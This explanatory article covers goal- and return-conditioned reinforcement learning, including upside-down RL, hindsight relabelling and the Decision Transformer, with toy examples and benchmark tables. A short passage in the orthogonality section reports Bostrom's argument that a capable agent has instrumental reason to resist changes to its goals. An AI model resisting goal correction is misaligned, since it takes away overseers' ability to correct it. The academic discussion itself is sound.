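# Return- and Goal-Conditioned Sequence Models: Giving a Fixed Model Its Objective as Input

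## Background: three ways to give an agent its goal

Return- and goal-conditioned sequence models are neural networks that receive their objective as part of their input. The objective may be a score to reach, a place to get to or a task described in words. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same whichever objective the user gives. More commonly, engineers have trained an agent for one objective and retrained it when the objective changed. The basic question about these models is whether a user can give a trained model a new objective without retraining it. If so, a second question is whether the model uses everything it has learned to pursue that objective, or only what training happened to connect with similar requests.

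### A robot on nine squares

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing actions to collect reward, and a toy example can illustrate most of it. A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid of squares. There is a cup of coffee in the top-right corner and a battery in the bottom-right corner. At each step the robot tries to move one square up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move.

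The robot's square is the *state* and its move is the *action*. After every move the robot receives a number called the *reward*. Reaching the coffee gives +10 and ends the episode, and any other move gives −1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The shortest route to the coffee takes four moves, so its return is −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "move up or right with equal probability unless a wall is in the way". *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains the same concepts for readers who already know some machine learning.

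The first move towards the coffee earns −1, exactly as a move into the wall does, so the immediate reward cannot tell a learner which is better. *Dynamic programming* solves this by working backwards, computing the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. A square next to the coffee is worth 10, since one move collects the prize. A square two moves away is worth −1 + 10 = 9, the next ones out are worth 8, and the starting corner is worth 7. In symbols, for a floor without any randomness,

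$$Q^*(s,a) = r + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

where *Q\** is the best return available after taking action *a* in state *s*, *r* is the reward for that move, *s′* is the state it leads to, and *a′* ranges over the moves available there. From the starting corner, "up" scores −1 + 8 = 7 and "down", into the wall, scores −1 + 7 = 6. Q-learning trains a network until the two sides of this equation roughly agree, and the policy is then to take the move with the highest score.

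In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot act in the environment and has only a fixed log of past episodes. The aim, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is to learn near-optimal policies from that log. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log is called the *behaviour policy*. Suppose the log mixes episodes in which the robot moved at random with episodes in which it went straight for the coffee. *Supervised learning*, which fits a network to reproduce labelled answers, can treat each recorded move as the right answer for its square, but the resulting policy imitates the whole mixture, including the random moves. Dynamic programming on the same log can produce a better policy than the behaviour policy because it scores the moves instead of copying them. However, *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*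 (2025) points out that the learned scores can be too high for actions that the log does not contain, and the policy then chooses those actions.

A *sequence model* is a network that predicts the next item in a series from the earlier ones. Language models do this with fragments of text. The robot's log can also be written as a series (square, move, reward, square, move, reward), and a network can learn to continue it. A network that predicts the next move serves as a policy, while one that predicts the next square serves as a *world model*, meaning information from which one can predict the effects of actions on the environment. The Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes a desired score as input along with the log, predicts moves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses the large-scale training of language models as a very general kind of sequence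 prediction, to which engineers could add explicit planning. According to the paper, it is an open question how far present models already do something like planning internally.

### A planner with an exchangeable reward

One way to build the robot is to keep the world model and the reward function separate. The world model records which square each move leads to. The reward function gives +10 for the coffee and −1 otherwise. The planner uses the world model to simulate sequences of moves, adds up the rewards along each, and carries out the first move of the sequence with the highest total.

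To send this robot to the battery, the user moves the +10 from the top-right corner to the bottom-right. The world model stays the same, and no training is needed. The planner has to search again because its old answers no longer hold. The best return from the starting corner is now 9, and "up", which used to be as good a first move as "right", is now a detour. One reason to learn a model, according to a lecture at McGill University, is that the reward may change while the layout and dynamics of the world stay the same.

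In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a planner of this sort for a dot moving through rooms and mazes. One network compresses an image of the scene into a list of numbers, and a second predicts how that list changes with each action. The training log contains no rewards. At test time the planner compresses an image of the goal in the same way, then searches for the actions that minimise the distance between the predicted lists and the goal's list, summed over the steps of the plan. Changing the task requires changing only this distance formula. In one test the team negated the formula so that the planner maximised the distance between its dot and a second dot chasing it, and its dot evaded the pursuer without further training.

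The separation had two drawbacks. Planning made evaluation about 100 times slower than running a policy directly. Where the training data were plentiful and good, the planner reached its goal in only about 80% of trials, compared with 86% to 100% for the five policy-learning methods tested. Sobal and colleagues suspect that a network trained to predict dynamics does not benefit fully from the good routes in the training data. These are simple navigation tasks, and the exact figures may not carry over to physical robots. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) still takes this approach, learning from pixels without rewards and ranking candidate plans by how far their predicted outcome is from the goal.

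The limiting case is AIXI, an idealized agent that predicts with a weighted mixture of all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that AIXI's objective can be changed too, by replacing the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions.

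A planner whose reward can be swapped can still produce a bad plan. If the robot's log never included the bottom-right corner, the world model may be wrong about it, and even a competent search for a route to the battery would then rely on wrong predictions.

### A policy trained on one reward

Suppose instead that we train a single network, without separate components, on the coffee reward until it outputs good moves. In the centre square, "up" is a good move because the top row lies above the centre and the coffee is at the right-hand end of that row. The network's output merges these two facts into one score. The coffee's location has no separate slot that a user could overwrite.

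When the goal changes to the battery, the weights have to change through further training on the new reward. With recorded data, this can mean recomputing every reward in the old log and running the learning again. Sobal and colleagues describe conventional offline reinforcement learning as limited to one task for this reason. The policy is fast and often very good at that task, but without retraining it will keep going up from the centre square, which is the wrong direction for a robot that needs the battery.

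Animals do not seem to be restricted in this way. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned to associate one lever with sugar juice and another with extremely salty water. The experimenters then put the rats into a bodily state they had never been in before, one that mimics salt deprivation, and the rats immediately went to the salt lever. Temporal-difference learning, the standard method for updating values from experienced rewards, predicts instead that the rats would keep avoiding that lever until they tasted the salt in their new state and found it good.

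The remedy that Millidge and colleagues propose is to learn one set of values per kind of reward and to add the sets up according to present need:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

Here *V<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the value of location *x* with respect to reward type *i*, such as food, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the current appetite for it. The demonstration uses a grid of 36 squares with three items. After learning, the agent can weight the items at 1, 0.5 and 0, and it immediately has a new value for every square. Our robot would keep one table for coffee and one for batteries.

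This avoids retraining only for mixtures of reward types that the agent has already learned about, because a new type has no table. Even for familiar types, the sum is guaranteed to be exact only when all the tables assume the same behaviour, which in the demonstration was random wandering. Adding the best routes to coffee and to a battery does not generally give the best route for an agent that wants both, because the "max" in the dynamic-programming equation does not distribute over sums. Still, the agent can change the appetites *m<sub>i</sub>* at run time without changing anything it has learned, which is already close to treating the goal as an input.

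### A policy that takes its goal as an input

The remaining design makes the objective an explicit input. The network receives the robot's square and a *command*, meaning any input that states the objective, and outputs a move. In standard notation, π(*a* | *s*) becomes π(*a* | *s*, *g*), where *g* is the goal. The network is trained on many pairs of situation and goal. Afterwards, in the centre square, it should output "up" or "right" for the command "coffee" and "down" or "right" for "battery". To change the goal, the user changes only the command, without retraining the network or running a search.

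*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work on selective attention by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Rudolf Huber in the early 1990s, in which extra inputs specified the learning system's task. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed networks for estimating values that depend on the goal. The approach is appealing partly because recorded data already contain usable goals. Any square the robot reached later in an episode can be labelled afterwards as the goal it was heading for. *VPFlow* (2026) describes how this relabelling makes one unlabelled dataset usable for training on many tasks. It also contrasts the resulting policies, which choose actions directly from a state and a goal, with systems that train a model once and then search through predicted futures for each new goal.

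*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a goal-conditioned agent as a map from histories and goals to actions. It grades such agents by two numbers, the maximum complexity of the goals and how far the agent may fall short of an optimal one on goals up to that complexity. The definition covers only inputs and outputs, so a planner that takes goals as input and an enormous lookup table would both satisfy it. Knowing that a model accepts goals as input therefore tells us little about how it is organized inside.

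One limit, which shows up even in simple settings, is that a command can express only what its format allows. In the chase described above, Sobal and colleagues could not test ordinary goal-conditioned policies, because those policies can be told to reach a state but not to stay away from one. This restriction comes from the command's format rather than from giving the goal as an input. HILP, whose policy takes a direction in a learned space as its command, could be included once the team reversed the direction, though it evaded the pursuer less well than the planner did.

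The other limit concerns the follow-up question of whether a fixed model makes full use of what it has learned. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes a method that selects transitions from the original data relevant to a trained policy's current state and goal, trains the policy on them for a few steps, and repeats this throughout the episode. The adapted policies did significantly better than the fixed ones across a range of simulated movement and manipulation tasks, so the data contained useful information that the fixed policies were not applying. This result does not show whether the fixed policies had learned that information but failed to use it, or had never learned it.

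### Building for any goal and switching between goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which agents are possible, so it does not imply that one can take an existing intelligent system and exchange its goal.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist. He does not argue that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense". He grants that the claim would be trivial for an agent with a separate, explicitly programmed utility function, since one could substitute another function. But he notes that neural networks and humans are not built that way, and he defends the claim for them on other grounds.

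The nine-square example shows how the two claims differ. Someone can train one network to fetch coffee and another, equally competent, to fetch batteries, which is enough to establish the possibility claim on this very small scale. Yet neither network can do the other's job without retraining. Conversely, a policy that accepts "coffee" or "battery" as a command can switch between them instantly but cannot pursue any other goal.

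*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios built on the orthogonality thesis highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This doesn't seem to refute Bostrom and Armstrong, since their thesis is about which agents are possible, and those can include agents whose knowledge and goals are thoroughly entangled. But it is a serious objection to the idea that a user can swap the goal of a running system. If learning has mixed knowledge and goals together, as in the coffee network, there may be no separate goal to remove.

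Bostrom gives a reason why switching an agent's goal might be harder if the agent is more capable. An agent that wants some future outcome is more likely to bring it about if it still wants it later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals. He adds that the orthogonality thesis does not mean it is easy in practice to give an agent a chosen goal.

Whether the argument about resistance applies to a model that takes commands depends on what counts as the model's goal. If the goal is whatever the current command states, every new command replaces it, and a sufficiently far-sighted agent might have reason to object. One could equally say that the model has a single fixed disposition to carry out the command it receives, and that a new command doesn't change this disposition. A robot that goes for the battery as soon as the command changes to "battery" fits the second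 description better, while one that keeps looking for coffee would be evidence against it.

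## Upside-down reinforcement learning: training a network to obey commands

A Q-learning network takes a state and an action and predicts the return. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead makes the desired return an input and the action the output. The network's input includes a command such as "get so much reward within so much time", and the network learns which action to take in response through supervised learning.

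The training examples come from the agent's own past. The training procedure treats the reward the agent collected over some stretch of time as the reward a user had requested, and uses the action the agent took at the start of that stretch as the correct response. This is called *hindsight relabelling*. It needs no teacher and no good behaviour to copy, because behaviour that earned a low score is a valid example of how to respond to a request for a low score.

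### Acting and learning

Schmidhuber divides the agent into two processes that run side by side, each with its own copy of the network.

In the acting process, the agent first sets a command, which consists of a desired reward and a *horizon*, the time left to collect it. Extra inputs can specify further goals. The network receives the command, the current observation, the latest reward and the previous action, and outputs a probability for each possible action. The agent draws an action from these probabilities, or occasionally picks one at random to explore. It then records the result and sets the next command. In the usual implementation, it does this by subtracting the reward it has just received from the desired reward, and one step from the horizon.

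For every pair of times in the record, the learning process calculates the total reward collected between them and the time elapsed. It then gives the network the observation from the earlier time, with this total and duration as the command, and adjusts the weights to make the network more likely to output the action the agent took at that time. Periodically, the acting process copies the updated weights and sends its newest observations to the learning process.

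The record may contain several right actions for the same command. If two equally long routes lead around an obstacle, a network that chooses between discrete actions learns to go left or right with equal probability at the fork, then follow the chosen route with high probability. Continuous steering angles are harder to learn. Suppose 0 means hard left, 1 means hard right, and both have earned the same high reward. A network that outputs a single number will learn the average, 0.5, and drive into the obstacle.

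*Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that takes a desired return and outputs all the weights of a second network, which acts as the policy. The same difficulty arises here on a larger scale, because if two very different stored policies earned the same return, training pulls the output towards their average, which may earn a different return. This problem rarely occurred in practice, possibly because the initial weights kept the search among similar networks. The generator could also produce policies for returns missing from its training data. It matched a more complex method on a simulated hopping task and earned a slightly lower return on a swimming task, 300 against 320.

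### Fifteen examples from five moves

Suppose the robot on the nine squares starts in the bottom-left corner, bumps into the wall below it, and then goes up, right, up and right to the coffee. Its rewards are −1, −1, −1, −1 and +10, so its return is 6. The table lists every command the learning process can extract from this episode, where "7 in 4" means a total reward of 7 in four moves.

| Square | Move taken | Commands that this move now answers |
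|---|---|---|
| Bottom-left corner | Down, into the wall | −1 in 1; −2 in 2; −3 in 3; −4 in 4; 6 in 5 |
| Bottom-left corner | Up | −1 in 1; −2 in 2; −3 in 3; 7 in 4 |
| Middle of the left column | Right | −1 in 1; −2 in 2; 8 in 3 |
| Centre | Up | −1 in 1; 9 in 2 |
| Middle of the top row | Right | 10 in 1 |

A network that has learned this table can do better than the episode that produced it. If the user asks for "7 in 4" in the starting corner, the only matching move is "up". That move earns −1, so the command becomes "8 in 3", and the table then leads through "9 in 2" and "10 in 1" to the coffee. The robot avoids the collision because training also included the part of the episode that began after it. If the user asks for "6 in 5", the robot will walk into the wall first. The command "−1 in 1" matches both moves recorded in the corner, so the network gives each a probability of one half.

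The first move begins five stretches, the second begins four, and so on, for a total of 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. An episode of *T* moves yields *T*(*T* + 1)/2 examples. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, this is 500,500, the "roughly half a million" that Schmidhuber mentions. These examples overlap heavily, so they are far less useful than half a million independent experiences. The computation needed to train on all of them grows with the square of the agent's lifetime, so Schmidhuber suggests that practical versions could use only some of them.

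### Asking for more than a given amount

Few users want a return of exactly 7. Schmidhuber therefore adds an input that is normally 0 and that changes the meaning of the command to "more than this much" when it is 1. To create training examples, the learning process takes a stretch and labels it with half of the reward it earned, or three quarters, or seven eighths. The robot's last four moves earned 7, so "up" in the corner also becomes an answer to "more than 3.5 in 4". (The fractions only work for positive totals. A stretch that earned −4 did not earn more than −2.)

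*Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) tested such commands with three settings: less than, exactly and more than. The simplest environment was a row of six levers, where the first gave a reward of 1, the second a reward of 2, and so on. The training procedure compared pairs of past episodes, so pulling the fifth lever could serve as an example of getting more than 3.

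The network learned all three relations. When the command specified an exact amount, it pulled the corresponding lever. When several levers satisfied the command, it tended to choose the highest-paying one. For "less than 4" it favoured the third lever over the first, and for "more than 4" it favoured the sixth over the fifth.

The opposite happened in CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart earns one point for each time step it keeps a pole upright. Here "more than" produced returns only slightly above the stated number, and "less than" produced returns far below it. Ashley and colleagues suspect that the stored data caused the difference. The lever agent kept only its latest 100 episodes, which filled up with high payoffs as the commands grew more demanding, while the CartPole agent kept every episode, including its early failures. If they are right, a "more than" or "less than" command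 only rules out some outcomes, and the mix of training data determines which of the rest the user gets.

### From random behaviour to high scores

Training a network to obey commands doesn't by itself maximise reward. An agent trained only on low-scoring behaviour learns to produce low scores on command, and someone still has to command high ones. Schmidhuber's acting process may set the command to a known upper bound on the reward, or to twice the highest total the agent has ever achieved. No past experience has the second total, so the scheme relies from the start on the network generalising beyond its experience. For example, the nine-square robot can earn at most 7 from its starting corner, so its training doesn't determine how the network will respond to a command for 14.

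Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a practical algorithm for tasks that come in episodes, with a more cautious rule for choosing commands:

1. Fill a buffer with episodes of random actions.
2. Train the network on stretches from the buffer. Each stretch starts at a random time and runs to the end of its episode.
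3. Select the episodes with the highest returns. Set the new horizon to their average length, and draw the new desired return at random between their mean return and the mean plus one standard deviation.
4. Run new episodes with these commands, add them to the buffer, keep only the best episodes up to a fixed number, and go back to step 2.

If the selected episodes returned 100, 110 and 120, the next command specifies a target return of at least 110 and at most 120, so the target need not exceed the best return so far. The agent improves partly by chance, because it samples its actions at random and some episodes return more than the target. Those episodes enter the buffer and raise the next target. In the tuned version for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the buffer held 600 episodes, the commands were based on the best 100, and each round added 20 new episodes.

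The team compared the method with five established reinforcement-learning algorithms over 20 runs per task. All four tasks were already solved in 2019, so the comparison tested only whether an agent trained purely by supervised learning could match the other algorithms' performance.

| Task | Compared with | Result of the upside-down agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander: land on a pad | DQN, A2C | Solved, with an average return above 200; similar to DQN, behind A2C |
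| TakeCover: dodge fireballs, using images | DQN, A2C | Clearly better than both |
| Swimmer: propel a jointed robot through fluid | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | Better than TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| Inverted Double Pendulum: balance a two-part pole | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | Much slower; most runs reached the maximum of about 9,300, but some failed |

The method had a clearer advantage when the team withheld all rewards until the last step of each episode. Most competing algorithms became unstable, very slow or useless, while the upside-down agent kept much of its performance without modification. Its training label is the total reward up to the end of the episode, which is just as easy to compute when all the reward arrives at the last step.

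Do such agents actually pay attention to the command? A network could simply learn one good policy and ignore the number. Srivastava and colleagues had trouble with this during development. When they just appended the command to the observation, results varied widely between runs, and they explain that a network can easily learn to give the command almost no weight, especially early in training when the data are uniform. The solution was to let the command multiply the network's internal signals. In one version,

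$$y = \sigma(Uc + p)\cdot f(Vo + q)$$

where *o* is the observation, *c* is the command, *U*, *V*, *p* and *q* are learned numbers, and *f* is a standard nonlinear function. The function *σ* squeezes its input to between 0 and 1, so the command acts as a set of dimmer switches on what the network computes from the observation.

With this design, one trained Lunar Lander agent produced average returns that closely followed the requested ones (correlation about 0.98), even though most of its later training used near-maximal episodes. But another agent, trained on the delayed-reward version, scored above 200 for almost any request and did worse only when the request was very low. A third agent, which differed from the second only in its random seed, followed its commands well. So the same code and task can produce a network with an adjustable objective or one whose objective is mostly fixed,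 and the user can't tell which they have from a high score.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues, 2024) keeps the algorithm but replaces the neural network with ensembles of decision trees, which make it easier to see which inputs matter. On CartPole, with a command of 200 points in 200 steps, the neural network averaged 199.9, the best tree method 199.3 and a random forest 188. On Lunar Lander, every learner failed within 500 training episodes. The neural network averaged −157 when asked for 49, and the random forest, the best of the group, averaged −55 when asked for 57.

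### Goal states as commands

Schmidhuber's commands can also include a goal state, which the learning process sets to whatever the agent observed at the end of a stretch of an episode. Moves two and three of the robot's episode took it from the corner to the centre, so "up" becomes the correct action for the command "be in the centre in two moves". The episode never visits the battery's corner, so relabelling cannot turn it into an example of reaching the battery. Schmidhuber also proposes commanding the agent to reach locations it has never reached, which again depends on generalization.

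The idea of relabelling experience with other goals is much older than upside-down reinforcement learning. Leslie Kaelbling described it in 1993, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) made it popular in deep learning. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm would learn only that the shot failed, though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Relabelling the shot with that goal is legitimate because the original goal influenced which actions the player chose but not how the puck moved.

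They demonstrated the effect with a string of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 per step until the string matches a randomly chosen target. A 40-bit string has about a trillion possible values, so an agent that explores at random almost never succeeds. A standard Q-learning network solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, which treats the string the agent reached as its target, the same kind of network solved it for up to 50 bits.

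Hindsight experience replay still depends on dynamic programming. It changes the goal attached to a recorded move, recomputes the reward and trains a value function on the result. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) dropped the value function in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. In *goal-conditioned supervised learning*, the agent tries to reach some goals, relabels each trajectory with the states it did reach, and trains the network to imitate the actions in the relabelled trajectories. It then collects new trajectories with the improved policy. A training example consists of a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, the action *a<sub>t</sub>*, the state *s<sub>t+h</sub>* reached *h* steps later, and *h* itself. The robot's five moves again give 15 examples.

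This is Schmidhuber's learning process with states in place of rewards. Srivastava and colleagues had to discard poor episodes to push the agent towards high returns, but when the aim is to reach any requested state, no episode is poor, so the agent can learn from every one.

The drawback is a weak definition of success. The agent has to be at the goal when time runs out, and it gets no credit for arriving sooner. The robot's first three moves (into the wall, up, right) also end in the centre, so bumping into the wall counts as a correct first move for the command "be in the centre in three moves". Ghosh and colleagues usually left the horizon out of the network's input. A network trained without it on this one episode would treat "down" and "up" as equally good moves towards the centre. They acknowledge that roundabout routes are possible in theory but found that the trained agents took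 fairly direct ones.

They compared their method with PPO and a value-based learner with hindsight relabelling on five simulated tasks. It won by a large margin at pushing an object and turning one with a robotic claw, won narrowly at Lunar Lander, and lost slightly to PPO at opening a door. Learning was much slower when a fixed policy collected all the data, and relabelling only with goals at most three steps away made the results worse. Exploration remained a weakness because the agent finds new states mostly through the randomness of its own actions.

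A single command can include both a desired return and a goal state. In *All You Need Is Supervised Learning*, Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues (2022) trained agents with a single architecture on several versions of CartPole, including one whose command contained a horizon, a desired return and a position for the cart. Removing parts of the command recovers older methods, such as a return-conditioned policy when only the desired return is left, or plain imitation of the data when there is no command. The agents learned in every version, although Arulkumaran and colleagues concede that specialised algorithms may do better. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* proves convergence to optimal behaviour for environments without randomness. It also states that the Decision Transformer essentially corresponds to a single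 round of this loop on recorded data.

### Relabelling in words

Schmidhuber also suggested that a person could watch a robot, describe its behaviour in speech or text, and let the robot learn to map the descriptions to what it had done. Obtaining the descriptions is the obstacle, because a program can detect which square a robot has reached but not which instruction it has fulfilled.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, used a vision-language model for this, which takes video and text as input. Suppose a robot fails to put the green container in the bowl but drops a roll of tape there. From the video, the model generates the instruction "put the tape in the bowl", or rejects the attempt if the robot only moved by accident. A second query checks which of the robot's attempts fulfil the new instruction. The robot's network then trains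 on both the original and the relabelled tasks, using reinforcement learning instead of pure imitation.

On a physical robot arm, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 training attempts, compared with 22% for the same reinforcement-learning method without relabelling. Without relabelling, the method learns nothing when every attempt at an instruction fails, because it learns by comparing those attempts. In a simulated kitchen, an agent that could not close a microwave reached 60% success with the help of relabelled examples such as "pull the microwave door open". Xu and colleagues think the agent could reuse what it had learned about the door, which would mean practice on one command improves performance on another.

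Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, did something similar for language-model agents that use websites and software tools. An agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price limit has failed its task, but the same work would suit a customer with a slightly larger budget. One language model rewrites the goal to fit what the agent did, and a second, independently trained model checks the new goal. Human raters judged 97% of the accepted goals on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, to be correct.

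Ding then trained four models, all from 2024, on the relabelled failures along with the successes. On held-out WebArena tasks, they succeeded 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points more often than the same models trained on successes alone. They also did 12 to 13 points better than models trained on the same failures with the original goals, so the improvement came from the new goals and not just from the additional data.

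## Decision Transformer: asking a sequence model for a score

Unlike an upside-down reinforcement learner, which alternates between acting and training, the Decision Transformer trains once, on a fixed log of past episodes. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) asked whether the methods behind language models could replace dynamic programming in offline reinforcement learning. They wrote each recorded episode as a sequence, trained a network to predict the actions in it, and then started a new sequence with the score they wanted.

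### Returns, states and actions as one series

The series contains three items, or *tokens*, for each time step *t*: the return-to-go *R̂<sub>t</sub>*, the state *s<sub>t</sub>* and the action *a<sub>t</sub>*, in that order. The return-to-go adds up the rewards from step *t* to the episode's last step, *T*:

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T$$

The nine-square robot's five-move episode becomes "6, corner, down; 7, corner, up; 8, middle left, right; 9, centre, up; 10, top middle, right". Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go instead of rewards because a move should depend on the reward still to come. If the sequence contained only past rewards, the user would have no way to request a score.

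The network receives the last *K* time steps, which makes 3*K* tokens. *K* was 20 for most of the simulated robots and 30 or 50 for the video games. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a second list that marks the time step. It is a *transformer*, the kind of network behind modern language models, which combines information from different tokens through *attention*:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

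Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is a list of numbers computed from token *j*, and *z<sub>i</sub>* is the new representation of token *i*. The weights *α<sub>ij</sub>* are never negative and add up to 1, so more weight on one token means less on the others. The condition *j* ≤ *i* ensures that *z<sub>i</sub>* doesn't depend on later tokens.

During training, the network predicts each action from its output at the state token just before it. When the actions are separate choices, the loss is

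$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \hat R_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \ldots, \hat R_t, s_t)$$

For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Neither loss favours high returns over low ones. The network also doesn't have to predict which state an action leads to, so training does not directly require it to learn a world model. Chen and colleagues also tried training the network to predict states and returns, but this did not improve its performance.

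### The loop at run time

To use the trained model, the user supplies a target return and the starting state. After each move the program subtracts the reward from the target, as in upside-down reinforcement learning:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t$$

Suppose *K* is 2 and the user asks the nine-square robot for a return of 6. To get this return from the starting corner, the robot must make five moves and hit a wall on exactly one of them. The table shows the first three steps of a run in which it hits the wall on the first move.

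| Step | Input to the network | Move | Reward | Next return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, corner | Down, into the wall | −1 | 6 − (−1) = 7 |
| 2 | 6, corner, down, 7, corner | Up | −1 | 7 − (−1) = 8 |
| 3 | 7, corner, up, 8, middle left | Right | −1 | 8 − (−1) = 9 |

By the third step, the original 6 has dropped out of the input, but the current return-to-go still reflects it. The model never fixes a complete plan in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every step conditions it again on the rewards and states that actually occurred. Unlike Schmidhuber's commands, the return-to-go contains no time limit, and the network's only information about time is the number of steps that have passed.

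A user who wants a good score still has to choose a target return. The model may imitate mediocre episodes if the target is too low, but a target that is too high may be outside the range of the data. Chen and colleagues mostly used expert-level returns for the simulated robots. For the video games, they used either the best return in the log or about five times that.

### Shortest paths from random walks

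A small demonstration shows how such a model might do better than its data. Chen and colleagues built a random graph of 20 nodes and recorded 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, none of them from an expert. The reward was −1 per step and 0 at the goal node, so the shortest path has the highest return.

The user doesn't know the length of the shortest path in advance, so in this experiment the model also predicted the return tokens. It estimated the probability of each path length *k* from the current node, and the program multiplied this estimate by (*T* + 1 − *k*)<sup>10</sup>, where *T* is the maximum length. With *T* = 10, a two-step path gets a factor of 9<sup>10</sup> and an eight-step path gets 3<sup>10</sup>, which is about 59,000 times smaller. The program therefore favors the short path unless the model gives it an extremely low probability from that node.

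The resulting paths were nearly as short as the optimal ones. Many reproduced a segment of a recorded walk, but 15.8% were new and joined pieces of different walks. Chen and colleagues present this stitching as policy improvement without dynamic programming. The example is favourable, though, because the model estimated the achievable return afresh at each node, so it could leave one walk and continue along a better one. In their other experiments, they updated the return-to-go only by subtraction.

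### The benchmark results of 2021

Chen and colleagues compared the model mainly with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a form of Q-learning that deliberately keeps its value estimates low. They also compared it with *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the log without any command.

The first test used four Atari video games and a log of 500,000 transitions, 1% of those a Q-learning agent collected during training. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a professional gamer.

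| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning the whole log | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Two other Q-learning methods scored below 20 on every game. The Decision Transformer was competitive with CQL on three games, but on Qbert it reached about a seventh of CQL's score and did no better than plain cloning. Its Breakout score varied by 97.5 points across three training runs, so its lead over CQL there is uncertain. The input history clearly mattered, since with *K* = 1 the score fell to 73.9 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent moves help the model identify which of the many policies in the log it is continuing.

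The second test used D4RL, a collection of logs for offline reinforcement learning. For each of three walking and running robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, it has one log from a mediocre policy, one of everything an agent did while training to that level, and one that mixes mediocre and expert behaviour. On a scale where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine logs, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for cloning. Its advantage was much larger when Chen and colleagues moved all the reward to the last step. On the mixed Hopper log, CQL's score dropped from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3.

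The Key-to-Door task tests the same ability. An agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and earns its only reward at a door in the third room if it picked up the key. The training logs contained only random moves.

| Training log | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning everything | Cloning only successes | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random trajectories | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% | 69.9% | 3.1% |
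| 10,000 random trajectories | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% | 3.1% |

Q-learning has to pass the value of reaching the door back through every step in the empty room before picking up the key gains any value. A return label connects the key to the door directly, because every move in a successful episode carries a return-to-go of 1 until the agent reaches the door. When Chen and colleagues had the model predict returns as well, its estimate of success changed during the episode, and its attention concentrated on the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door.

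### Cloning only the best episodes

The two tables above include a much simpler method, *percentile behaviour cloning*, which imitates only the best few per cent of the log. If it does as well as Decision Transformer, asking for a high return may do little more than select good episodes.

On D4RL, cloning the best 10% of the data did as well as the Decision Transformer, averaging 56.7 against 56.1 across eight logs, including two for a robot arm that reaches for a target. Cloning everything averaged 39.5. On Atari, cloning the best 10% did poorly on all four games, probably because a tenth of an already small log is too little to learn from. Chen and colleagues conclude that the Decision Transformer also learns from episodes unlike the one the user requests. They add that percentile cloning is not a realistic method, because finding the right percentage requires trying each candidate in the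 environment.

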